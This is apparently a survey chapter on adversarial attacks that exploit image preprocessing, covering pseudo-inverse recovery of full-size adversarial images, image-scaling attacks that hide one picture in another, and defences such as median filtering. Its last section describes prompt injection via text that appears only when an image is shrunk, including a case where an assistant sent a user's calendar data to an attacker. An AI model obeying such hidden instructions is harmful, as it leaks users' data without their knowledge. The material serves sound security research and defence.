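Most photographs have far more pixels than an image network takes in, so the classifier shrinks them first. An 896 × 896 photograph has 802,816 pixels, while a network that takes 224 × 224 images needs only 50,176. The preprocessor, which crops, resizes or compresses the image, is much easier to invert than the network. An attacker can therefore find a low-resolution adversarial image with any of the attacks above, then look for a full-size photograph that shrinks to it. This search, called recovery, produces full-size adversarial images.

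### The nearest full-size image

Ordinary resizing is linear. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted sum of full-size pixels, and the weights are the same for every image. If we put the weights in a matrix M, with one row for each pixel of the small image, shrinking an image x gives Mx.

In the example, M has 50,176 rows and 802,816 columns for each colour. Fixing the small image leaves 752,640 dimensions free, so normally infinitely many photographs shrink to it. In extreme cases, the valid range of pixel values can rule out all but one. For example, if the classifier shrinks photographs by averaging blocks of pixels, a completely white small image can come only from a completely white photograph.

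The attacker wants the photograph nearest to the original xₒ. Let z be the small adversarial image and d = z − Mxₒ the change it makes to the small original. The full-size perturbation δ must satisfy Mδ = d. Any δ is the sum of a combination of M's rows, Mᵀλ, and a part perpendicular to all the rows. The perpendicular part adds length without affecting the small image, so the shortest δ leaves it out. Putting δ = Mᵀλ into Mδ = d gives MMᵀλ = d, and therefore

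δ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹d = M⁺d.

The matrix M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. The nearest full-size image is

xₒ + M⁺(z − Mxₒ).

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) uses this formula instead of the gradient searches of earlier work. Almost all entries of M are zero, so the calculation is fast even for large photographs.

For a function that averages two pixels, M = (½, ½) and M⁺ adds the same amount to both. To raise the average by 0.1, M⁺ raises each pixel by 0.1, a change of length 0.14. Raising only one pixel by 0.2 would also raise the average by 0.1, but that change has length 0.2.

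### Sampling and averaging

Suppose the classifier shrinks an image by a whole number k on each side, so that each pixel of the small image corresponds to a k × k block of the original. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from each block. Each row of M then has a single 1, and MMᵀ is the identity matrix. Recovery changes only the copied pixels, by the amounts in d.

Block averaging gives every pixel in the block a weight of 1/k². Each diagonal entry of MMᵀ is k² × (1/k²)² = 1/k², so M⁺ = k²Mᵀ, which adds each small pixel's change to all k² pixels of its block. The table compares the size of the recovered perturbation with that of d.

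| Measure of size | Nearest-neighbour sampling | Block averaging |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length | same | k times |
| ℓ1 norm | same | k² times |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | same | same |
| Root-mean-square change per pixel | 1/k | same |

When resizing averages pixels, the factor k is the same one that Shafahi and colleagues found for enlarged MNIST digits, and it doesn't make the perturbation more visible. When resizing samples pixels instead, the attacker does gain an advantage. At k = 4, the attacker leaves 15 of every 16 pixels unchanged, which reduces the root-mean-square change to a quarter.

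Neither method lets the attacker reduce the largest change to a pixel. An average can't change by more than the pixel that changes most, as Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* for every filter whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. This limit can fail when a filter has negative weights. For example, one common bicubic filter uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction when it samples halfway between two pixels. An attacker who lowers the pixels with negative weights and raises the others can change a pixel in the resized image by up to 1.25² = 1.56 times the largest full-size change.

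### When the best small perturbation is also the best large one

Recovery finds the nearest photograph for one small adversarial image, but a different small adversarial image might have a nearer one. The length of the recovered perturbation is

‖M⁺d‖₂ = √(dᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹d).

If MMᵀ = cI for some number c, this equals ‖d‖₂/√c. Recovery then multiplies the norm of every d by the same factor, so the smallest low-resolution perturbation also gives the smallest full-size one. Sampling satisfies the condition with c = 1, and block averaging satisfies it with c = 1/k². Cropping also satisfies it, since it copies some pixels and discards the others.

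Filters that overlap break the condition. Suppose three pixels in a row become two, the average of the first and second and the average of the second and third. The middle pixel affects both outputs, and

MMᵀ = ¼ × [2 1; 1 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Raising both outputs is relatively easy, because a change to the middle pixel helps with both. Raising one and lowering the other is harder, because the middle pixel is no use.

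| Change to the small image | Its length | Nearest full-size change | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, −0.10) | 0.141 | (0.20, 0, −0.20) | 0.283 |
| (0.12, 0.12) | 0.170 | (0.08, 0.16, 0.08) | 0.196 |

If both changes fool the network, an attack on the small image selects the one of length 0.141, although the other gives a shorter full-size perturbation. The recovered perturbation is at most √(a/b) times as long as the shortest one that fools the network, where a and b are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of MMᵀ. Here the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, so the factor is at most √3 ≈ 1.73.

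For a flat boundary with normal w, the shortest perturbation of the small image points along w, while the shortest perturbation of the full-size image points along MMᵀw after resizing. These directions agree only if w is an eigenvector of MMᵀ, so unless MMᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the two minima differ for some boundaries.

The formula can also give values outside the valid pixel range. For example, a block of two pixels with values 1 and 0.6 has an average of 0.8. Raising the average to 0.9 with the formula gives 1.1 and 0.7, but 1.1 isn't a valid value. The nearest valid block with that average is (1, 0.8), which requires a change of 0.2 instead of 0.14. A small perturbation that brightens parts of the photograph that are already white may need a longer full-size perturbation than the formula gives. Sampling avoids this problem because the attacker copies valid values from the small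 adversarial image.

Lower bounds also carry over to the full-size image. If the network has a certified ℓ2 radius of r around the small image, any full-size perturbation that changes the label must have an ℓ2 norm of at least r/√a. For averaging over 4 × 4 blocks, √a = 1/4, so a certified radius of 0.5 for the small image becomes 2 for the photograph.

### How much an attacker gains by knowing the resize

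Sitawarin and colleagues tested recovery on ResNet-18, a photograph classifier that takes 224 × 224 images. The attacker sees only labels. In the ordinary attack, which they call "unaware", HopSkipJump searches among 1024 × 1024 images as if there were no resizing. In the second, the attacker shrinks the photograph to 224 × 224, attacks the small version directly and then recovers a full-size image. The second attack works if the service accepts images of any size and leaves 224 × 224 images unchanged.

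The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of untargeted perturbations for 1,000 test images, measured at full size, with 5,000 queries per image. With no resizing, the mean was 3.6.

| Resizing from 1024 to 224 | Unaware attack | Attack with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |

The first row shows a reduction by a factor of about 4.5, close to 1024/224 ≈ 4.6. With nearest-neighbour sampling, only one full-size pixel in 21 affects the result. The unaware attack spreads its changes over all the pixels and shrinks them all in proportion as it moves back towards the original. Its perturbation is therefore about √21 ≈ 4.6 times as long as the part that falls on the sampled pixels. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.57 gives 16.5, the measured mean.

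In tests of QEBA, the label-only attack that uses low-resolution noise, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attack still hadn't caught up with the informed one at 50,000. With cropping from 256 to 224 pixels, the gap was much smaller. The unaware attack averaged a distance of 4.2 and the informed one 3.6, and their ratio was again close to that of the image sides, 1.14.

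The bilinear result is also predictable. This version of bilinear resizing averages the four full-size pixels around each sampling point. Going from 1024 to 224 pixels, the groups of four don't overlap, so MMᵀ is diagonal. With the usual sampling positions, its diagonal entries range from 0.25 to 0.75, because some sampling points lie almost on a pixel and others midway between four. If the small perturbation is spread evenly over the image, recovery should lengthen it by a factor of 1.57. Sitawarin and colleagues measured factors between 1.55 and 1.67 across three untargeted and four targeted attacks. For a flat boundary, the best possible factor would be about 1.51, so attacking the small image first makes the full-size perturbation only about 4% longer than it needs to be.

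Overlap matters much more when the reduction is slight. Sitawarin and colleagues write that recovery is always preferable to the unaware attack, but their results for bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels include clear exceptions. The last column gives results for a full-size search that accounts for the resizing.

| Attack, 256 to 224, bilinear | Unaware | Recovery | Informed search at full size |
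|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 5.1 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 40.8 | 46.2 | 34.0 |
| QEBA, targeted | 21.9 | 21.5 | 22.0 |

Neighbouring groups now share pixels. By the same kind of calculation, recovery lengthens a smooth perturbation by a factor of at most 1.14, but it can lengthen one that alternates from pixel to pixel by a factor of up to about 4. HopSkipJump builds its perturbations from random noise, which contains many such alternations. QEBA uses smoother noise, which probably explains why its mean rose only from 19.1 without resizing to 21.5 after recovery, a factor of 1.13.

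### Rounding

The formula gives real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 whole levels. Suppose a pixel in the small image has to rise by 1.5 levels and the classifier resizes by averaging 4 × 4 blocks. No full-size pixel can rise by 1.5, but raising eight of the 16 by 1 and the other eight by 2 gives a mean of 1.5. The ℓ2 length of the change is then √(8 × 1 + 8 × 4) ≈ 6.32 levels, instead of 6 without rounding, and the largest change to any pixel is 2 levels instead of 1.5.

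A full-size file can therefore represent some small images more precisely than a small file can. With 16 pixels per block, the attacker can adjust each mean in steps of 1/16 of a level, provided the preprocessor keeps fractions. For example, raising five of the 16 pixels by one level raises the mean by 0.31, but rounding would remove this change if the attacker saved the small image directly. Nearest-neighbour sampling doesn't allow these finer steps, because each small pixel depends on only one full-size pixel.

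Some preprocessors round again after shrinking, which makes the preimage larger. If the mean of a block starts at exactly 100 and the small pixel has to become 102, any mean between 101.5 and 102.5 works. The arrangement above gives 101.5, where the result depends on how the software rounds ties. Raising one more pixel by one level gives 101.56, which rounds to 102, so the attacker changes the small pixel by 2 levels while changing the mean by only 1.56.

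When the resizing filters overlap, rounding one full-size pixel affects several pixels in the small image, so finding the nearest whole-number solution is a hard combinatorial problem. An attacker can usually avoid it by moving the small image slightly past the decision boundary before recovering the full-size image, then rounding the result and checking the label again. If the filter's weights are non-negative, rounding changes each pixel in the small image by at most half an intensity level.

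### Compression and several steps in a row

JPEG compression divides the picture into 8 × 8 blocks, converts each block into frequency strengths, and rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step. For the rounding alone, we could find the nearest preimage by moving each strength just far enough to round to the required value. In practice, JPEG also converts the colours, often reduces the colour resolution, and rounds the final pixel values. There is no general closed form for the nearest preimage under the whole process, let alone under compression by a neural network.

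Rounding also interferes with the attack on the small image. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's direction from tiny random changes, and rounding erases many of them. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore designed the Biased-Gradient Attack, the informed full-size search in the last table. It applies the preprocessor to each random copy before sending it, and uses the change that survives to estimate the gradient. It then carries this gradient back through a smooth approximation of the preprocessor. For recovery, it minimises

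‖x − xₒ‖² + λ‖t(x) − z‖²,

where t is the preprocessor and z the processed adversarial image. The attack needs the network to misclassify t(x), but t(x) doesn't have to equal z. A binary search looks for the smallest λ that achieves this, with one query for each value.

The next table gives mean ℓ2 lengths for untargeted HopSkipJump, with the best settings found for each attack.

| Preprocessor | Unaware attack | Biased-Gradient Attack |
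|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 256 levels | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

For every preprocessor here except rounding to 256 levels, the Biased-Gradient Attack's mean is below the 3.6 for a network without one. Coarse rounding can magnify a perturbation, because a tiny increase can raise a pixel just below a threshold by a whole step. With 16 levels, each step is 17 times the usual size. Compression may also move the clean image closer to the boundary.

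The results depend heavily on the attack's settings. At JPEG quality 60, the Biased-Gradient Attack averaged 22.2 with its default settings, about 15 times its best result. Even after tuning, it was slightly worse than the unaware attack for targeted HopSkipJump at quality 100, at 32.5 against 31.9.

Real systems often apply several preprocessing steps in a row. If they are all linear, we can multiply their matrices and use the pseudo-inverse of the product. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest undoing the steps one at a time in reverse order, which is simpler but can give a longer perturbation. For example, if a classifier shrinks a photograph and then crops it, undoing the crop first keeps the discarded border of the shrunken image unchanged, even though the border has no effect on the label. The two methods give the same perturbation if MMᵀ is a multiple of the identity, where M is the resize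 matrix.

If any step is nonlinear, the attack has to treat the whole chain as a single preprocessor. The mean distances below are for targeted QEBA.

| Chain | Unaware attack | Biased-Gradient Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 256 levels | 122.4 | 97.9 |
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |
| Resize 512 to 224, round to 64 levels | 89.8 | 49.0 |

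Knowing the preprocessor still helps, but the perturbations are much larger than for most of the preprocessing steps on their own. The same attack's perturbations averaged 19.6 when the only step was nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224.

### Searching at full size

A year before Sitawarin and colleagues, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, modified label-only attacks to exploit the resize throughout the search. They draw random noise at the small size and convert it to full size, so every query tries a change that will survive shrinking. Solving for the exact full-size noise each time would be slow, so they approximate it with one gradient of the mismatch between the desired and actual small images. For a linear resize M and small noise u, this gradient points along Mᵀu, which is the direction of the exact solution M⁺u whenever MMᵀ is a multiple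 of the identity. In a test on 50 face images, the exact and approximate methods gave nearly the same median perturbation, 1.68 and 1.72.

Gao and colleagues divided each ℓ2 length by the resizing ratio to compare images of different sizes. The table gives medians after 20,000 queries for ImageNet photographs shrunk from 672 to 224 pixels before they reach ResNet-50.

| Attack | On the small image | At full size, ordinary noise | At full size, noise adapted to the resize |
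|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

These results agree well with the recovery results. Without the division by 3, the median distances for HopSkipJump are 0.94 on the small image, 2.46 at full size with ordinary noise, and 0.84 at full size with adapted noise. The unadapted attack again needs a perturbation longer by a factor of roughly the resizing ratio, while the adapted attack needs one about as long as on the small image.

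On face images, raising the resizing ratio from 3 to 5 lowered the scaled median from 1.17 to 0.70, compared with 3.58 for the small image. These are improvements by factors of 3.1 and 5.1 over the small image, almost exactly the resizing ratios, because the experiments used OpenCV's linear resizing. At an odd whole-number ratio, this method samples only the middle pixel of each block, just as nearest-neighbour sampling does. With block averaging, a larger photograph would not have lowered the scaled median.

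Gao and colleagues also tried the attack on a commercial image-labelling service. After 3,000 queries, the scaled median was 1.92 at full size and 7.42 for small images. These figures are less reliable than the laboratory ones, because the small-image median was 6.64 after 2,000 queries and should not have risen with more queries. The difference between full-size and small images is still large.

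In Gao and colleagues' tests, attacking the small image first and then recovering a full-size one did much worse than searching at full size. Sitawarin and colleagues found nearly the opposite. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 pixels, perturbations from untargeted HopSkipJump averaged 3.7 with recovery and 3.9 with the noise that Gao and colleagues propose. For the targeted version, the averages were 33.3 and 112.6. The difference in recovery methods probably explains much of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used an iterative search that allows a small mismatch with the small image, while Sitawarin and colleagues' pseudo-inverse matches it exactly. Label-only attacks end right next to the boundary, where even a slight mismatch can restore the original label.

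They then tested defences built against image-scaling attacks, which make a photograph show different content when it shrinks. One defence replaces each vulnerable pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. This works well against attacks that replace the whole picture, because the attacker must change many pixels by a large amount. But an adversarial perturbation only needs to shift the median slightly, and the attack still reached a scaled median of 0.68, compared with 0.94 on the small image. Replacing each vulnerable pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour stopped the improvement. On average, this gives every pixel in the neighbourhood equal weight, much like block averaging, so the attacker no longer has unimportant pixels to leave unchanged.

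### Enlarging the noise instead

A simpler way to build a full-size adversarial image is to enlarge the small one with ordinary software. *A strategy creating high-resolution adversarial images against convolutional neural networks* (Leprévost, Topal and colleagues, 2022) bases its first method on enlarging the small image. In 900 of 1,000 trials on ten networks, the result got the target label with a probability of at least 0.55. But a 224 × 224 image contains none of the photograph's finer detail, and enlarging it can't restore that detail. The result may therefore be an approximate preimage, shrinking to nearly the right image, but still be far from the original photograph.

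Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari (2023), in *Creating High-Resolution Adversarial Images Against Convolutional Neural Networks*, keep the detail by enlarging only the perturbation. Their "noise blowing-up" method has four steps:

1. Shrink the photograph and attack the small version.
2. Subtract the small original to get the noise d.
3. Enlarge d and add it to the full-size photograph.
4. Shrink the result and check its label.

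The method uses an enlargement L in place of the pseudo-inverse M⁺ used for recovery. Shrinking the full-size adversarial image gives Mxₒ + MLd, which equals the small adversarial image only if MLd = d. With block averaging and a whole-number ratio, copying each small pixel into its block meets this condition and is exactly the pseudo-inverse. Leprévost and colleagues use Lanczos filters for both enlarging and shrinking. These wide, smooth filters produce less blocky noise, but shrinking doesn't exactly undo enlarging, so the attack has to push the small image further past the boundary than it otherwise would.

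The main advantage of noise blowing-up is speed, because the search takes place at 224 × 224 whatever the photograph's size. Leprévost and colleagues earlier ran an evolutionary attack, which improves a population of images by random changes, directly on full-size photographs. After 40 hours, it showed no convincing sign of success on any of them.

Topal, Mancellari and colleagues tested the method more widely in *The Noise Blowing-Up Strategy Creates High Quality High Resolution Adversarial Images* (2024), using 100 photographs, seven attacks and ten networks. It succeeded in 75% of targeted cases and 64% of untargeted ones, and a slight modification raised the success rates above 98.9%. The title uses "high resolution" loosely, since only nine of the photographs had more than a million pixels and many were about 375 × 500, roughly twice the networks' input size on each side.

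In a follow-up, *PoI+NBU*, Mancellari, Topal and Leprévost (2025) speed up the attack on the small image and leave the enlargement step unchanged. They use another network to find the pixels that matter most for the current and target labels, and change only those. They report a gain of about 65% against MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones. The detailed comparison behind this figure averages results from only two photographs, so the gain on others could be quite different.

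None of these methods is designed to minimise the full-size perturbation. Anyone who knows the resizing step can use its pseudo-inverse to get a shorter perturbation for the same small image, except where enlargement already gives the same perturbation. The enlarged noise may still look better, since the shortest perturbation can consist of isolated dots or visible blocks.

### An unknown or variable resize

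A preimage of one resizing function is usually not a preimage of another. Topal and colleagues compared Lanczos and nearest-neighbour resizing at each step of noise blowing-up. With Lanczos throughout, the target label's probability fell by only 0.04 on average between the small adversarial image and the final result. When only the last shrinking step used nearest-neighbour sampling, the probability fell by 0.50 from a starting value of 0.55. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes the same sensitivity in images with hidden content, which worked only when the attacker and the classifier used the same resizing function.

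Preimages can also help identify the preprocessor. If a guess about it is correct, all images that the guessed function maps to the same small image must receive the same label, so a difference in their labels proves the guess wrong.

Newer attacks are often designed to work after many kinds of resizing instead. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) averages the loss over random sizes, filters and crops at every step. *RAID* (2025) provides a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. It builds one 256 × 256 perturbation for all the detectors, applying each detector's preprocessing during optimization. These methods optimize an image to work after several preprocessors, so they give up the shortest perturbation for any one of them.

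The size can vary even within a single system. Many image-editing models accept photographs of different sizes but shrink large ones to their own working size. Guo and colleagues study how owners can protect their photographs from AI editing by adding faint noise that disrupts the editor, without knowing how far the editor will shrink the picture. The researchers assume working sizes from 0.25 to 4.2 megapixels, so a 12-megapixel photograph might shrink by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1 on each side.

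Noise made for one resizing ratio can vanish at another. Suppose a pattern designed for a ratio of 4 makes neighbouring 4 × 4 blocks alternately lighter and darker by the same amount. If the editor averages 8 × 8 blocks instead, each one contains two light blocks and two dark ones, and the perturbation cancels out. At a ratio of 2, the pattern survives, but each light or dark block shrinks to 2 × 2 pixels instead of one, and the network may react differently.

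We also cannot choose a separate perturbation for each resizing ratio. Averaging by 4 gives the same result as averaging by 2 twice, so the half-size image determines the quarter-size one. Nearest-neighbour sampling leaves more freedom, since different ratios may copy different pixels.

Guo and colleagues propose SRIM, a method that tracks how well the noise works at about six ratios and usually improves it at the ratio where it works worst. They compared edits of the protected and unprotected photographs using LPIPS, a score for how different two images look to people. For one version of the FLUX.2 editor and changes of up to 4/255, noise computed at one megapixel by an earlier method scored 0.189 at a ratio of 2 but 0.077 at a ratio of 8. At their weakest ratios, the best published method that averages over random ratios scored 0.192 and SRIM scored 0.463.

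The exact filter matters much less once the noise covers a range of resizing ratios. In a smaller test, SRIM's weakest score was 0.398 with Lanczos resizing and 0.397 with bicubic or block averaging. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced it to 0.150. In these experiments, the perturbation disrupts an editor's image encoder instead of changing a classifier's label, but it has to survive the same kind of resizing.

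For a classifier that accepts several sizes, the pseudo-inverse still works if the attacker knows the rule that sets the working size, because the photograph's dimensions then determine M. If the classifier takes the photograph at its original size, M is the identity and recovery adds no pixels.

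## Images whose content changes when they are shrunk

Recovery starts from a small adversarial image that still looks like the original photograph, but the mathematics doesn't require this resemblance. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker starts from a small picture of something else and looks for a full-size photograph that shrinks to it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made a picture of a sheep that became a picture of a wolf when the preprocessor reduced it from 672 × 224 to 224 × 224 pixels.

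A classifier that labels the small picture "wolf" is correct, and a person who saw that picture would give it the same label. With an adversarial example, the classifier's label would still differ from the person's after the resize. *Decamouflage* (2020), which presents a way to detect image-scaling attacks, also defines them by what people see before and after scaling.

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, tested such images on Inception v3, a classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. Inception labelled 86.9% of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly. After Lohn hid a second photograph in each one, Inception gave the correct label for the hidden photograph in 86.6% of cases and for the visible one in 0.2%.

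The effect also occurs without a classifier. Several web browsers showed Xiao and colleagues' image of a sheep as a wolf when the page displayed it at 224 × 224 pixels.

### Hiding one picture in another

Let S be the full-size source image, T the small target image and Δ the change to S. Xiao and colleagues solve

minimise ‖Δ‖₂ subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ and S + Δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The tolerance τ is the most that any value in the shrunken image may differ from the target. It is usually set to 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

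The length of Δ depends on the resizing filter and on how different the target is from the shrunken source. The network doesn't appear in this problem, so the distance to its decision boundary has no effect. The problem is much easier than finding a minimum perturbation that crosses the boundary, because resizing is linear. This makes the problem convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Without the tolerance and the valid range, the pseudo-inverse formula for recovery would give the solution.

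Suppose a 4 × 4 block of the source is light grey, with every pixel at 0.8, and the matching target pixel is 0.2. With τ = 0.01, the pixel in the shrunken image has to fall to 0.21. Under nearest-neighbour sampling, the attacker lowers one pixel by 0.59 and leaves the other 15 unchanged. Under block averaging, the shortest change lowers all 16 pixels by 0.59, which makes the target visible in the full-size image.

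Solving for every pixel of a large image at once is slow, so Xiao and colleagues split the problem. Common software shrinks an image horizontally and then vertically. Their method works backwards, first finding a tall, narrow image that shrinks vertically to T, then a full-size image that shrinks horizontally to the narrow one. It can solve each column or row separately, though the result is slightly less precise.

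They tested the attack on four commercial image-recognition services by hiding the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other subjects. Three services gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label every time, and the fourth tagged more than 60% of the images as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. The services didn't disclose their preprocessing, but only a few filters and input sizes are common, and 150 test images were enough to check 600 combinations.

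Some pairs of pictures don't work well. A dark target hidden in a white photograph leaves visible dots, and a photograph only slightly larger than the classifier's input has too few spare pixels to hide the change.

### Why so few pixels matter

In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the weakness to filters that skip most of the photograph's pixels. If the filter is σ pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor of β on each side, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². Shrinking from 1024 to 224 pixels on each side gives β ≈ 4.57. The table uses the filter widths they found in OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries.

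| Filter | Width | Largest share of pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 4.8% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 19% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 77% |
| Area averaging | 4.57 | 100% |

With nearest-neighbour sampling, the attacker can replace the whole shrunken image by changing less than 5% of the original photograph's pixels. The share falls for larger photographs, to 1.2% at 2048 × 2048 pixels.

The bicubic figure overstates how safe the filter is, because an attacker can concentrate on the few pixels that get most of the weight. When the filter samples halfway between pixels in both directions, the four nearest pixels have weights of 0.32 each, and the other twelve have weights of at most 0.04 in magnitude.

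Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people and asked which objects they could see. In attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the reduction factor exceeded 5. The Pillow library widens its bilinear and bicubic filters as the reduction increases, so every pixel affects the shrunken image. Participants always spotted the hidden picture in attacks on those filters.

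The photograph also has to be built for the classifier's exact input size. Lohn's images, built for a 299 × 299 input, never made a second classifier with a 224 × 224 input give the hidden label. They did lower its accuracy on the visible photographs from 71.3% to 34.3%, because stray pixels from the hidden pictures appeared in the shrunken images.

### Averaging the pixels or rebuilding them

The simplest defence is area averaging, which gives every pixel in a block the same weight. Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks against it, one that spreads the change over the block and one that changes as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target label, but parts of the target were visible in every full-size image. The second attack still had to change about half the pixels in most images, and at least 28% in every image. Choosing a source that already resembled the target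 didn't hide the change either.

When an image was made for a weaker filter, averaging leaves traces of the hidden picture in the small image, and the classifier sometimes gets the original content wrong. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a median filter of the kind that Gao and colleagues later tested. The filter rebuilds the pixels that the resize will use and excludes those pixels when computing each median.

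With this median filter, none of the existing attacks produced the target label, and the classifier returned its original prediction for 99.6% to 100% of the attack images. It kept its prediction for about 99% of unaltered photographs. A faster version of the filter, which copies a random neighbour instead of the median, restored the original prediction in 88% to 98% of cases. Attackers who knew about the median filter had to change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood before the attack began to work, and even changing 20% left obvious traces.

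Lohn got similar protection from antialiasing, a TensorFlow option that makes the filter use many more pixels. It cut the rate at which Inception gave the hidden label from 86.6% to 0.3%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about two percentage points and made resizing large images much slower.

These defences work because replacing a picture requires a large change, which they make visible. Quiring and colleagues' similarity scores for the attack that spread its change over each block correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.37 per entry, more than a third of the range from black to white. An adversarial perturbation can be far smaller. The average DDN perturbation on ImageNet had a length of 0.36, which is 0.0009 per entry for a 224 × 224 image, or about a quarter of one brightness step.

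With block averaging, the root-mean-square change is the same at full size as in the shrunken image. An attack is noticeable if it has to alter every pixel by a third of its range, but not if it has to alter them by only a quarter of a step.

Quiring and colleagues point out that an image-scaling attack would work even on a network perfectly resistant to adversarial examples. The network would receive an ordinary picture of a wolf and label it correctly.

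### Adversarial noise that the resize switches on

Some attacks combine features of both kinds. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, built images that pass a label check at full size but are misclassified after scaling or JPEG compression. The shrunken image still looks like the original to a person, so these are adversarial examples, even though the resize triggers the error. The full-size image has to stay on the correct side of the decision boundary while the processed version crosses it.

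The attack adds coarse noise that misleads the classifier and fine noise that counteracts it until preprocessing removes the fine detail. Suppose the coarse noise raises two neighbouring pixels by 0.03 each, and the fine noise raises one by 0.03 and lowers the other by 0.03. The pixels in the full-size image then change by 0.06 and 0. Averaging them cancels the fine noise and leaves the coarse change of 0.03.

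Area averaging therefore doesn't defend against this attack, and can trigger it. Zou and colleagues found that the attack remained effective with area, bilinear, bicubic and nearest-neighbour resizing. They had trained the network that generates the coarse noise on a range of image sizes and compression levels, so they didn't need to know the exact preprocessor.

No pixel value changed by more than 16/255. After preprocessing, the attack fooled networks that Zou and colleagues class as robust up to 96.3% of the time on average, 13.5 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. They use "robust" loosely, since only four of the eight networks had adversarial training. The attack was less reliable at keeping images correctly classified before preprocessing. At that stage, ordinary networks gave the correct label for about 63% of the images and adversarially trained ones for about 84%.

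The label-only attacks of Gao and colleagues, which adapt their noise to the resize, are an easier case. They exploit the same unused pixels as the sheep and wolf example, but their small images keep the original content, so they too produce adversarial examples.

### Pictures that survive averaging

A picture can also be made to change with size without relying on skipped pixels. Yu, Fu and colleagues (*Resolution Attack*, 2025) generated images that show one object at 512 × 512 pixels and another at 64 × 64, such as a guitar that becomes a dog. The dog is in the broad areas of light and dark, and the guitar is in the fine detail. Shrinking removes the detail, so the dog is visible to people too.

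The method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For most of the 300 steps, the model estimates the noise twice, once for the dog and once for the guitar, and the method combines the coarse part of the estimate for the dog with the fine part of the estimate for the guitar. The first 20 steps use only the dog, to set the overall layout, and the last 20 use only the guitar.

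Across five ImageNet classifiers, 43.6% to 71.4% of the images received the intended label at both sizes. When the small image also had to resemble a particular photograph of a dog, the range was 42.6% to 77.1%. These images fit the definition of an image-scaling attack, because a person would agree with the label at each size. But the attacker has to generate a new full-size picture instead of making small changes to an existing one.

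Area averaging can't remove the second object because it preserves broad areas of light and dark. Quiring and colleagues described their reconstruction filter as preventing all possible variants of the attack. That claim is too broad if it includes images like these, though it may well hold for attacks that rely on a few heavily weighted pixels.

These images pose a limited practical threat because they have to be shrunk so much. The five classifiers take inputs of 224 to 384 pixels on a side, and they usually gave the label of the large object when the images were 512 × 512. Yu and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 before submitting them, so a real attack would need some other step, such as heavy compression on a website, to do the same.

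### Hidden text and current models

Newer systems often use vision-language models, which take images and text together and reply in text. An attacker can hide written instructions that appear when the image is shrunk, and the model may follow them. This is a form of prompt injection. The model may read the small image correctly, but the user never saw the instructions in it.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several products, including some built on Google's Gemini models, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). In one case, hidden text led an assistant to send a user's calendar data to an attacker. The assistant was set to use outside tools without asking the user. Trail of Bits notes that newer models less often require a fixed input size, but the software around them may still shrink large images. The report gives no success rates.

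*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) tried to improve such attacks by adjusting the image after each reply from the model. It reports a success rate of 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt. The evidence for both figures is weak. The detailed results give 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two versions of the method, on only 20 images, and no breakdown for the attacks that don't adapt. One version reportedly took 23.4 rounds per success but only 12.5 calls to the model per trial, although every round requires a call.

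It's also unclear whether Chameleon is an image-scaling attack. It starts from random noise at full size and keeps changes that bring the model's reply closer to the goal, much like the attacks that search for a decision boundary. Zeeshan and Satti don't show that a person could read an instruction in the shrunken image. They also don't report a test without shrinking, so the noise might have worked anyway.

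*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with more reliable figures. The researchers hid text in the coarse patterns of 300 generated images and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted an attack as successful if a model didn't report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did once the image was shrunk.

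| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
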